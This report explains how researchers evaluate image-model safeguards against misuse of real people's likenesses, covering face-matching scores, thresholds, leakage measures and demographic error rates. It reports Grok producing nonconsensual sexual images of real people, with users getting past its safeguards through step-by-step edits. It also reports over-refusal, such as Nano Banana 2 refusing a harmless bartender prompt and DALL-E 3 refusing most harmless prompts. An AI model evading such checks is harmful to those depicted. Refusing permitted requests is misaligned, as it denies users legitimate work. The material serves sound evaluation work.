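# Measuring how reliably image models protect real people's likenesses from misuse

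## How image models come to depict real people, and what a test of protection measures

An image model is a program that makes pictures from a written request (a prompt), an existing picture, or both. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, many of them photographs of people. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools make 4 billion pictures a week. An unknown share of these pictures show a likeness, meaning a depiction that a viewer can recognise as a particular real person. Developers add safeguards to stop users from abusing other people's likenesses, and researchers test whether those safeguards work.

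A picture can be recognizable as a particular person without showing their face. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, searched court cases going back to 1858 for a definition of likeness. They found no objective trait that defines it, and concluded that it depends on whether viewers take the picture to show that person. In one American case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B, arguing that an album cover put his back tattoos on a model whose face did not show. Most tests of likeness protection rely on face-comparison software, which would not match that cover to him.

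### Three routes from a real face to a generated one

A user can request a real person's likeness by typing their name. If the training images included enough captioned photographs of that person, the model may have linked the name to the face and can reproduce it, which researchers call identity memorization. This mostly exposes famous people. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four downloadable models on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries and compared the results with real photographs. Resemblance tended to be closer for people whose entries had more readers, but the correlation was only moderate (0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model). When a model has not linked a name to a face, it usually generates a plausible face based on the sex and ethnicity the name suggests. That face can look realistic without resembling anyone in particular, so a realistic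 portrait is not evidence that the model has learned the person's likeness.

When a user uploads a photograph, the model can depict a person whose face it has not already learned, so anyone whose photograph a user can get is exposed, famous or not. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied sexualised images of real people that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made in public threads. Private individuals were 22.7% of the targets, almost as many as celebrities (23.9%). In 2024, Bariach and colleagues wrote that systems of this kind typically alter only the area around a face and cannot depict the person flexibly, but this is no longer true. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes edits that change an image's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images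 2.5* (2026) advertises better preservation of the people and things in uploaded photographs.

The third route is fine-tuning, in which the user trains a copy of a model further on photographs of one person until a chosen label produces that person's face. A popular technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores the result as a small add-on to the original model. Fine-tuning requires more photographs and effort than an upload, but it works on anyone too. Unlike an upload, it produces a file that strangers can download and use without having any photographs of the victim. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found many such models on public sharing sites.

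Typing a name may amount to supplying a photograph when a product can search the web. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product's "thinking" mode can use live web search. A system that looked up a picture of the named person would not need to have memorized the face, so a name alone could be enough to depict anyone who has a photograph online. A tester would have to check whether a given product does this for private people.

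### The layers of a product's safeguards

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data, which OpenAI does to reduce personal information and explicit material. When filtering fails, a prompt containing only a person's name produces their face. Bariach and colleagues also raise a theoretical case in which the prompt "person" returns a damaging picture of somebody well known. Checking the prompt could not prevent this, since the prompt is innocent. It is hard to confirm from outside that filtering worked, because a model that never learned a face produces much the same pictures as one whose developer filtered it out. For example, Alper and colleagues note that the Flux family of models draws celebrities poorly and that users have speculated about whether its developer removed names from the captions.

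The next layer of protection is refusing the request. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks the request against the company's policy before the image model receives it. The dangerous failure is accepting a harmful request phrased in harmless words. Fontana and colleagues found that users often made changes step by step, asking for a different outfit, then a new pose or a thinner fabric, so they want safeguards that cover the whole conversation. The layer can also fail by refusing too much. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyping, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests. One of the prompts it refused on all three tries described a bartender who had just taken a customer's order.

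If the user uploads a photograph, a further check examines it. A filter that looks only for forbidden content in the upload will let through an ordinary portrait of a clothed stranger, whatever edit the user requests. OpenAI's September card therefore lists a check that analyzes the picture and prompt together. This check fails if, for example, a stranger's holiday photograph reaches the image model with an instruction to undress her.

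The check on the finished image is the last one before the user sees it, and it fails when it lets through an image that breaks the rules. Nudity is easier to catch because anyone can recognize it. Bariach and colleagues contrast it with a picture of police officers arresting Donald Trump, which causes harm only when viewers know who he is and that he was facing trial. To catch such an image, a checker has to identify the person, usually by comparing face embeddings (lists of numbers that represent faces), and it also needs some knowledge of the world.

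Once a fake is published, the remaining protections are tracing and removal. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to each file and adds an invisible watermark. Platforms take reports from victims, and some services offer likeness detection, which searches published images or video for a person's face. These protections fail when nobody finds the fake, or when somebody finds it but nobody acts on it. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues (2024) in which reports of nonconsensual sexual images led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removals.

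These layers protect people very unevenly across the three routes. Someone who runs a fine-tuned model on a home computer faces no request, upload or output checks unless they choose to install them. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused only 3.0% of the harmful prompts it was given, even with an external image checker switched on. Victims of that route are protected almost entirely by training-data filters and action after publication.

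### Depiction and misuse

Many generated likenesses are unobjectionable, such as a cartoon of a president, a labelled illustration for a news story, or a selfie edited to put the user on the moon. The misuses that developers and regulators worry about most are sexual images, impersonation, fraud and political fakes.

Bariach and colleagues made an early attempt to sort the damage. Their taxonomy has seven kinds of harm:

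- reputational harm, with financial and political losses that follow from it
- sexual harm
- child sexual abuse imagery
- security harm, such as blackmail and fraud
- representational harm, where a model draws a person through the stereotypes in its training data
- misinformation and the erosion of trust in pictures generally
- "illocutionary" harm, where a fake forces its victim to speak up and deny it

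They also asked when each harm occurs. A misleading picture of a politician causes no harm until somebody shares it, but some sexual harms, and all harms from child abuse imagery, begin when the image is made. On this view, product developers must prevent the harms that begin when an image is made, while platforms can deal with much of the harm that comes from sharing.

The paper states that it inferred many of these harms from earlier face-swapping technology. Its sexual category remains all too relevant. Fontana and colleagues estimate that about 3% of some 50,000 conversations in which Grok produced an image, in February and March 2026, yielded nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The paper's division of roles between developer and platform is less applicable now, because Grok's replies on X are public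 posts, so making an image there also distributes it.

Whether a picture is abusive often depends on consent, so a list of harms is not enough to identify individual abusive pictures. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, gives the example of a pornographic actor who has willingly released a scene. Someone re-enacts it frame by frame with a body double and uses software to put the actor's face on the double. The result looks exactly like the original and reveals nothing new, yet Kirkpatrick holds that it wrongs the actor, much as forging a man's signature on a cheque wrongs him even when the cheque is for the exact sum he owes. With the actor's permission, the same footage would wrong nobody. Canada's Privacy Commissioner reasoned along similar lines, concluding in June 2026 that X and its sister company xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using personal information to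 generate sexualised deepfakes (*Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, 2026).

Kirkpatrick's argument helps explain why consent matters, but it is less useful for deciding which requests a tester should mark as forbidden. Under it, caricatures and oil paintings are acceptable because the artist's own skill comes between the subject and the picture. Taken literally, it would rule out a satirical image of a politician that a model generated without permission, which many product rules allow. Product rules also change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, OpenAI replaced its blanket restrictions on depicting public figures with an opt-out in 2025. A refusal that was correct under the old policy could be a mistake under the new one, so a test has to state whose rules it applies and the date of those rules.

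No filter can determine consent from a photograph and a prompt alone, which also limits the protection it can provide. Suppose a woman uploads a beach photograph of herself and asks for a different swimsuit, and the next day a former partner uploads the same file with the same words. A safeguard that has only the photograph and the prompt has no basis for treating the two requests differently, so it will either refuse the woman or serve the former partner. A better classifier will not help, because the missing information is not in the image. It has to come from consent verification, which checks that the person depicted has agreed.

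### Safeguard recall and over-refusal

Two quantities describe how well safeguards separate misuse from permitted depiction. Safeguard recall is the share of harmful requests or images that the safeguards catch. The over-refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that they refuse. The table sorts ten invented requests to an imaginary product whose rules permit swimsuit edits only with the consent of the person shown.

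| | The product refuses or blocks | The product delivers the image |
|---|---|---|
| **The rules forbid it** | Swimsuit edit of a woman's photograph, uploaded by a former partner; a colleague's profile picture with the clothes removed; a film star endorsing a bogus investment | A mayor pocketing cash, in the style of a press photograph |
| **The rules allow it** | The same swimsuit edit, uploaded by the woman herself; a president drawn as a weathercock | The user's selfie on the moon; a labelled news illustration of a finance minister; Marie Curie for a school poster; a retirement card from a photograph the retiree supplied |

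The product caught three of four harmful requests, a recall of 75%, and refused two of six allowed ones, an over-refusal rate of 33%. A product that refused everything would score 100% on both measures. Publishing only its recall could therefore make it look flawless even though it would be useless.

Real systems have come fairly close to this. Cheng and colleagues wrote matched sets of harmful and harmless prompts, including one set about individuals' private information (not their faces). On that set, the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, refused 93% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones. The version OpenAI sold to programmers refused 55% of the harmful prompts and 7.5% of the harmless ones. The ChatGPT version had much higher recall, but it barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

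A refusal rate alone is even less informative. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested two systems by asking them to alter 100 photographs of real faces along sensitive attributes such as sexual orientation. Gemini refused 2.75% of the requests and GPT refused 21.25%. Nobody can tell which system behaved better without first deciding which edits the rules allow. In the invented table, the product refused five of ten requests, but it could have had the same refusal rate if it had refused five allowed requests and fulfilled every harmful one.

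Recall also depends on which pictures are in the denominator. OpenAI's April card counts only pictures that the model generated and that an automated judge, also a model, labeled as breaking the rules. Recall is the share of those pictures that the prompt check or the image check would have caught. A model that turns harmful requests into harmless pictures shrinks that pool, so recall can fall even as fewer bad images reach users.

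Recall and the over-refusal rate also don't measure what share of refusals are mistakes, which depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, recall is 95% and the over-refusal rate is 1%. Out of a million requests, the product refuses 950 harmful ones and 9,990 allowed ones, so more than nine refusals in ten are mistakes. That is a strong commercial reason to loosen a safeguard, and a reason to measure both rates again after every change.

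### The questions for a full evaluation

1. Does the generated face belong to the person in question, and how often does the software that decides this get it wrong?
2. Do those errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others?
3. Has the model memorized the person, and if the developer tried to remove the face, is it gone?
4. When a user asks for a named person, does the product refuse the harmful requests and fulfil the permitted ones?
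5. Does protection hold when the face comes from an uploaded photograph or a fine-tuned model?
6. Can the product establish that the person depicted has consented?
7. Once a fake is public, does anyone find it and take it down?
8. How many trials, on how many people, would justify calling the protection reliable?

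## How software decides whether a generated face is a particular person

Testers checking whether a model has produced a real person's likeness may have thousands of pictures, too many to show to people. They usually use a face recogniser instead, the kind of program that unlocks phones and checks travellers at border gates. Engineers designed these programs to compare photographs, but a generated face isn't a photograph of anyone, so there is no true answer to whose face it is. A recogniser can only establish that the face is about as close to someone's photographs as two photographs of one person usually are to each other.

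### From a picture to a score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on photographs of patients with rare genetic diseases and described in *FaceKit* how to check whether its invented faces reveal the identities of real patients. In their procedure, which is typical, a detector finds the face and marks five points on it, normally the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, shifts and resizes the picture until those points sit in standard positions, and crops it to 112 by 112 pixels. The alignment keeps a tilted head or a distant camera from being mistaken for a difference between people, and the crop removes the body, the setting and much of the hair.

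The recogniser turns the crop into a face embedding, often a list of 512 numbers. Developers train the recogniser on photographs of many thousands of people until it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. No single number represents a feature such as nose length or eye colour, so an embedding can be interpreted only by comparing it with another from the same recogniser.

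The comparison treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows. For embeddings a and b, the similarity score is the cosine of that angle:

s(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The score ranges from −1 to 1. If embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) would score 8 / (3 × 3), or 0.89, while (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) would score 0.

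Genuine photographs of one person score well below 1 against each other because they differ in age, expression and light, so a score is not a percentage of likeness. In *MYSTIQUE*, a study of face swapping, Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 0.677 for a real photograph of a person against 24 others of the same person.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The tester picks a threshold score, and pairs of images that reach it count as the same person. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, because some strangers look alike and some photographs of the same person look different.

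Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*. They used 200,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of pictures from the web. Half the pairs showed the same person. Their results give the following rates for AdaFace, a well-known recogniser.

| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 different-person pairs | Misses per 100,000 same-person pairs |
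|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5,620 | 5,620 |
| 0.192 | 100 | 6,050 |
| 0.234 | 10 | 6,130 |

A stricter threshold cuts false matches from 100 to 10 and adds only 80 misses. But more than 5,600 same-person pairs fail at every threshold in the table. That is odd for a good recogniser and suggests an error before the comparison stage. Perhaps the detector cropped a bystander's face.

Each recogniser needs its own threshold. On these pairs, an FMR of 0.1% required a threshold of 0.17 for LVFace, 0.19 for AdaFace and 0.27 for MagFace. A tester who used AdaFace's threshold with MagFace would get more false matches than intended.

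### Choices that change the result

The tester also has to decide what to compare the generated face with. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) averages the embeddings of a person's reference photos into one, which reduces the effect of any single photo's pose and lighting. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) compares the face with each reference photo separately and keeps the highest score. Ren, Zhang and Xia work for Phota Labs, which sells one of the systems in their comparison.

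These methods give different numbers for the same picture. Suppose there are ten reference photos, each with an embedding of length 1, and they score 0.6 against one another on average. The average of the ten embeddings then has length √(1/10 + 9/10 × 0.6) = 0.8. A face's score against that average equals the mean of its ten separate scores divided by 0.8. A generated face with a mean score of 0.24 against the individual photos would score 0.30 against the average, so with a threshold of 0.27 it would be rejected by one method and accepted by the other. Keeping the highest of the ten scores also inflates the result, because a stranger gets ten chances to match, and an FMR of 0.1% per photo can become nearly 1%. Each method is sound as long as the tester sets its threshold by running the same method on known strangers.

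Scores also depend on whether the generator has already seen the reference photo. A system that pastes an uploaded face into a new scene will score very well against that upload, even if it would draw the person badly from another angle. *AnyPhoto* (2026) therefore uses similarity to a different genuine photograph as its main measure, and separately reports how far each result is skewed towards the upload. A pasted face is still a likeness, and often a more damaging one, so tests of safeguards should count it. In comparisons of generators, though, prior access to the reference photos can change which one ranks first. Ren and colleagues scored pictures against the same photos their own product, Phota, had used to build its profile of each person, but gave general-purpose models only one photo for generating a new scene. Adding Phota raised the mean score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 on that task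 from 0.64 to 0.78. In Cheng and colleagues' *MYSTIQUE* study, giving face-swapping methods 24 photos instead of one raised their scores by 0.06 to 0.13, so extra photos alone might account for much of Phota's lead.

Evaluators must also choose how to summarise scores across many pictures. A mean hides the spread. If one generator scores 0.30 on every picture, and another scores 0.55 on half and 0.05 on the rest, their means are equal, but at a threshold of 0.40 the first never matches and the second matches half the time. Ren and colleagues instead plot the match rate (the share of pictures at or above the threshold) across a range of thresholds. The match rate is more informative about misuse because an abuser can generate twenty pictures and keep the best.

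Results given as a percentage of the starting score are harder to interpret. Nair and colleagues put photographs of celebrities through four successive edits and reported the average percentage fall in score. On one set of photographs, most editing models lost around 30%, which the paper describes as preserving more than 70% of a person's facial identity. The researchers had kept only photographs from that set with starting scores above 0.95, so a 30% fall leaves about 0.67. Two ordinary photographs of one person score roughly the same, so these edited faces would still match easily. The worst model, Flux-Dev, lost 89%, which leaves about 0.10, a score expected for two different people. The starting scores are suspiciously high for separate photographs of one person. The filter may have favoured pictures with a near-duplicate among the reference photos, in which case scores fell partly because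 the edited pictures no longer closely matched those near-duplicates.

Some generated pictures contain no face that the detector can find, and the match rate depends on whether they are counted. If 60 of 100 pictures have a detectable face and 30 of those match, leaving out the other 40, as Chen and colleagues do, gives a match rate of 50%, while counting them as non-matches gives 30%. Counting them can make a model seem better at protecting likenesses when it has only become worse at drawing people. For this reason, *Set You Straight* (2025), a study of erasing celebrities from models, reports the share of clearly recognisable faces separately. Leaving them out can also mislead, because the detector may miss a cartoon or a turned head that any viewer would recognise. Reporting the number of pictures made, faces found and faces matched lets readers work out either rate.

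### Searching a large gallery

Sometimes the tester has no particular person in mind and wants to know whether a generated face belongs to anyone in a gallery, such as the model's training photographs. The software then makes one comparison for every picture in the gallery, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the gallery holds N pictures, none of them of the right person, then

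expected chance matches = N × FMR

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

CASIA-WebFace, a collection that researchers often use to train face software, holds about 494,000 photographs. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, a face that belongs to nobody in the collection should match about 494 of those photographs. Even at an FMR of one in a million, comparing a face with a million pictures produces one chance match on average, and the probability of at least one is about 63%.

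The expected number of false matches is correct whether or not the comparisons are independent, but the 63% assumes that they are. In practice they are not, because a gallery usually holds several photographs of each person, and a face that resembles one of them tends to resemble the others. False matches therefore cluster, which makes a search more likely to return none. This clustering matters little for CASIA-WebFace, which has photographs of 10,572 people. Even if all the pictures of a person always matched or failed together, the face of someone not in the dataset would match about 11 people on average, with a chance of roughly 1 in 39,000 of matching nobody. To reduce the chance of any false match to 5% in a gallery of 494,000 independent pictures, the tester would need an FMR of about one in ten million.

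All this assumes that the false match rate (FMR) fits the faces being compared. A rate measured on random pairs of strangers will be too low for pairs of the same sex and age, and the rate also differs between ethnic groups.

### Matches with people the generator never saw

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, showed how much these problems can distort a published result. They studied nine synthetic face datasets, which are collections of generated faces for training recognisers without real people's photographs. The privacy benefit disappears if the generated faces depict people from the generator's training data, a problem called identity leakage.

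The usual test for leakage is a gallery search. Researchers choose a similarity threshold that gives an FMR of 0.1% on pairs of strangers from LFW, find the closest real photograph to each generated face, and report the share of generated faces whose closest match reaches the threshold. The European border agency Frontex recommends an FMR of 0.1% or lower for automated border gates, which compare each traveller with one passport. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran the test with five recognisers, separately and with their scores averaged. The table gives some of their results for the HyperFace dataset.

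| | CelebA | FFHQ | WebFace4M | CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did HyperFace's generator use these photographs? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Leaked" faces according to IResNet18 | 0.3% | 7.5% | 100% | 100% |
| According to TransFace | 57.4% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| According to EdgeFace | 97.4% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| According to all five recognisers, averaged | 8.8% | 42.4% | 100% | 100% |

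Every face in HyperFace appears to have leaked from CASIA-WebFace, which its generator never used. All or nearly all the faces in each of the study's nine datasets matched someone in CASIA-WebFace and someone in WebFace4M, a collection of 4.2 million photographs, whether or not the generator had used either collection. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this phantom leakage. When they paired real people in CASIA-WebFace with the most similar photograph of somebody else, those pairs also passed the threshold. The CelebA column shows that changing only the recogniser can move the result from 0.3% to 97.4%.

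Multiplying the FMR by the number of photographs in the gallery explains the columns of 100%, but not the results for CelebA. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs, so at an FMR of 0.1% each generated face should match over 200 of them by chance, but IResNet18 found almost no matches. The FMR measured on LFW evidently did not hold when IResNet18 compared generated faces with CelebA photographs. The generated faces in all nine datasets were less similar to CelebA than to the other collections, possibly because the pictures look different. A tester should therefore measure the FMR on the same kind of pictures as those being tested.

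As a replacement, Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose Scaled Overlap, which asks whether generated faces are closer to real people than real people are to each other. For every generated face, they find the highest similarity to any real photograph, averaging the scores of the five recognisers. For every real face, they find the highest similarity to a photograph of somebody else. The measure is then

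Scaled Overlap = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

where f_S is the distribution of the generated faces' scores and F_R(x) is the share of real faces with a score below x. In words, it is the chance, out of 100, that a randomly chosen generated face has a closer real neighbour than a randomly chosen real face has. Suppose four real faces have nearest-stranger scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. Generated faces scoring 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 exceed 25%, 50% and 75% of these, which averages to 50, the neutral value. If the generated faces scored 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 instead, the result would be 75, a sign of leakage.

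The false signs of leakage disappeared under this measure. HyperFace scored 5.3 against CASIA-WebFace and only 0.2 against CelebA, although its generator had trained on CelebA. The researchers also averaged all the images of each invented person into one embedding and repeated the calculation. Three datasets then rose above 50: IDNet (57.1) and SFace2 (68.5) against CASIA-WebFace, and CemiFace (93.3) against WebFace4M. In CemiFace, 5 of the 55 images for each person turned out to be copies of real photographs. Removing them lowered the score only to about 89, so the remaining images also resembled real people.

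A high Scaled Overlap is good evidence of leakage, but a low value is weak evidence of safety because the measure averages over a whole dataset. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested it by mixing real photographs into HyperFace, and it rose linearly with the share of real ones. If that trend holds and 1% of HyperFace's images were perfect copies of people in CASIA-WebFace, each scoring the full 100, the overall figure would rise only from 5.3 to about 6.2. Copies would have to make up about 47% of the dataset before it passed 50. A thousand copied people in a collection of 100,000 images would therefore barely change the score. The researchers accept that the measure cannot pick out individuals and recommend direct comparison with several recognisers instead. The measure also requires the generator's training photographs, which developers of commercial image models seldom disclose. And if the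 real collection lists one person under two names, people listed as different will look more alike than they should, which hides leakage, so the researchers suggest treating a value slightly below 50 as the limit.

Chen and colleagues apply a similar control to single images. They keep some patients' photographs out of training and measure how closely each of these patients resembles anyone in the training set. They then set the threshold so that a known share of the held-out patients, say 1%, would match by chance. If clearly more than 1% of the generated faces match, the generator has probably copied someone. This method accounts for both the size of the gallery and the type of picture, but only someone who can retrain the model without those patients can use it.

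### Do the scores match what people see?

Since viewers decide what counts as a likeness, a recogniser is useful only as far as its scores match their judgments. To test this, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, asked 78 people to judge 480 sets of images. Each set had a photograph and two versions edited to change features such as the eyebrows, the hair or the width of the jaw, and people chose the version that looked more like the original. AlignFace, a model the researchers trained on most of these answers, matched people's choices on 87.0% of the sets kept for testing. ArcFace, one of the most widely used recognisers, matched them on about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. A general-purpose measure of image similarity did as well as ArcFace.

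Huang and colleagues blame the recognisers' smaller training sets, but the task may explain just as much. Both edited versions came from a photograph of the same person, and recognisers learn to ignore many of the differences between them. Hair length, for example, influenced raters more than any other feature when they judged faces from their own ethnic group, but a recogniser has to identify people after a haircut. The study shows that ArcFace is a mediocre guide to which of two similar faces looks closer, but it doesn't measure how often ArcFace would be wrong about whether a picture depicts a given person. The 87% applies to clear cases within a narrow range of faces, because the researchers dropped sets on which raters were closely divided and used photographs of only 120 people, all White or Asian.

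Cheng and colleagues' *MYSTIQUE* study found a sharper conflict between ArcFace scores and human judgement. InSwapper, an older face-swapping program, scored 0.715 under ArcFace, while a real photograph scored 0.677 and the researchers' own method scored 0.601. Yet raters who saw three photographs of the person judged the new method's picture the better likeness in 98% of its trials against InSwapper. On rendered heads whose true shape the researchers knew, InSwapper mostly kept the jawline of the person whose face it was replacing, and ArcFace responds little to face shape. Giving InSwapper more photographs of the person raised its score but barely changed the jawline error. A score higher than a real photograph's is a warning sign that a system has learned to produce faces that score well on recognisers, which can happen when its developers use a recogniser as a training target.

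Human raters are also imperfect judges. In that study, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Raters chose the same picture as the better likeness and the more realistic one in 87% of trials, so some may have picked the better-looking image. The raters also did not know the people in the pictures. Victims of a fake usually worry most about friends, family and colleagues, who know their faces far better than a stranger can from three photographs.

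Ren and colleagues at Phota Labs addressed this by using raters who knew the subject. Ten people agreed to take part, and only they and people who knew them personally compared the pictures, without knowing which system had made each one. Across about 1,000 comparisons, the raters favoured the company's own product. They were the right kind of rater, but the result reveals little about likeness because they were told to weigh it together with picture quality and how well the system had followed the request. A win might come from any of these. The study also did not show the same pairs to strangers, so it could not measure how much familiarity matters. A tester could measure this by asking both groups only whether the picture shows this person, and comparing their answers with a recogniser's.

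### Other automated judges

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, can also compare faces. The tester shows the model two pictures and asks whether they show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) compared 27 open models on six standard tests. The best was right 81.1% of the time on average, against 97.3% for a dedicated recogniser, and many of the others did no better than chance. The best model scored 93.3% on LFW but 66.0% on pairs of photographs taken 30 years apart. A yes-or-no answer also gives the tester no threshold to adjust.

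Newer models have improved a great deal. Estrada-Real and colleagues asked four of them to score each pair of faces between 0 and 1. The best, Google's Gemma 4, separated same-person from different-person pairs better overall than any of three dedicated recognisers. When the threshold was set to make its two error rates equal, both were 1.3%, compared with 5.6% for the best recogniser. AdaFace did better at strict thresholds. At an FMR of 0.1%, Gemma missed 6.9% of same-person pairs and AdaFace missed 6.1%, but at 0.01% Gemma missed 21.4% while AdaFace still missed 6.1%. This may be partly because these models tend to give round scores such as 0.85 or 0.90, so a small change in the threshold can change the result for thousands of pairs at once.

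Gemma's overall lead deserves some suspicion. The recognisers received tightly cropped faces and the vision-language models received whole photographs, so cropping errors could lower only the recognisers' scores. In Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's tests, a recogniser trained by AdaFace's method was right on 99.8% of pairs from LFW, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate above 5% on photographs from the same collection. LFW is also an old, public set of web pictures, many of well-known people, so a model trained on much of the web may recognise who is in each picture. It would lose that advantage with private individuals.

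Averaging several answers makes coarse scores finer. When there are several photographs of each person, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) scores every possible pair and takes the mean. With scores in steps of 0.05, averaging 20 pairs gives steps of 0.0025. Estrada-Real and colleagues instead combined models, passing the scores of Gemma and another model, Qwen, to a third. This cut misses to 5.2% at an FMR of 0.1%, but the combination still missed 22.0% at an FMR of 0.01%. Finer steps alone evidently do not solve the problem at the strictest settings. Vision-language models also give a written reason for each score, which may help a person review doubtful cases, although that reason may not be what produced the score.

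A celebrity classifier takes one picture and returns the most likely name from a fixed list, so it needs no reference photos. Studies of concept erasure often use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, released in 2019. *MACE* (2024) built its test around 200 celebrities whom the detector identified with more than 99% accuracy in pictures from the original model, and *UnHype* (2026) still uses it for every accuracy figure in its celebrity test. High accuracy on those pictures does not guarantee accuracy on the odd or damaged faces that an altered model produces. *Z-Erase* (2026) warns that classifiers of this kind can miss faint traces of a person, raise false alarms, or count a ruined picture as a successful removal. These studies also count only the detector's top answer, so a picture passes as safe even if the right name came a close second. A classifier that lists only celebrities also cannot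 test a private person's likeness.

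## How face-matching errors differ between groups and distort the results

Face recognisers' error rates vary with people's ancestry, sex and age. If a tester finds that an image model reproduces Black celebrities more often than White ones, they can't tell from the reported rates alone whether the model has learned the Black celebrities' faces better or the recogniser produces more false matches between Black faces.

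### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

Most systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs large public tests of face recognition. A fixed threshold produces more false matches in one group than in another whenever strangers in the first group get higher similarity scores against each other. Suppose scores between strangers average 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both. At a threshold of 0.30, the false match rate (FMR) is 0.09% for A and 0.62% for B, seven times as high. Raising the threshold to 0.40 makes false matches far rarer in both groups but doubles the ratio to about fourteen, so strict thresholds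 tend to produce the largest ratios.

If same-person scores are also higher in group B, B will have fewer misses than A at the same threshold. A group can therefore have more of one kind of error and fewer of the other, so a single accuracy figure for each group can mislead.

The two errors also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false matches occur even between perfect photographs, mainly because the two faces are similar. They become more common in a group when an algorithm's similarity scores are higher for that group, which can happen when the training photographs included too few of its members. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an extreme example. A recogniser whose training set contained only one Black person would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and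 would learn nothing that distinguishes one Black face from another.

Misses depend much more on the quality of the picture. NIST's examples are lighting that leaves dark skin underexposed or fair skin overexposed, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or very short person. Better photography reduces these misses but does little to correct the shifted scores.

Bad pictures can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother's NIST slides, *Face Recognition* (2026), show that very small images of different people can get high similarity scores, and that turning the head raises both error rates. A group whose pictures are consistently worse can therefore have more of both errors. The same would happen in a likeness test if a generator drew some groups' faces with less detail or in poorer light.

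### What NIST has measured

The best-known results come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asians, which suggests that training data partly explains the high rates in other algorithms.

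The misses followed a different pattern. In American police photographs, which follow a lighting standard designed to work across races, White and African American people had the fewest misses. In hurried border-crossing photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the most. This reversal is consistent with poor image quality causing most misses.

NIST now updates its measurements as developers submit new algorithms. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall FMR is 0.00003, or one in about 33,000. It then measures the FMR on pairs of high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Matching the pairs makes a large difference to the FMR. Grother's slides show that, for men aged 20 to 35, a recent algorithm from the company Innovatrics confused two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana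 about once in 1,550, but confused a Pole with a Ghanaian only about once in a million comparisons or less often.

The table gives ratios for some accurate algorithms. All but the last row come from the Federation of American Scientists' report, which used NIST's March 2025 results.

| Groups compared | Algorithm | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35–50 | The most accurate overall | 358 |
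| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | The most accurate overall | 17 |
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | Average of the top ten | 23 |
| Women and men | Average of the top ten | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20–35 | Average of the top ten | 2.9 |
| Men aged 20–35 born in Ghana and in Poland | Innovatrics | 15 |

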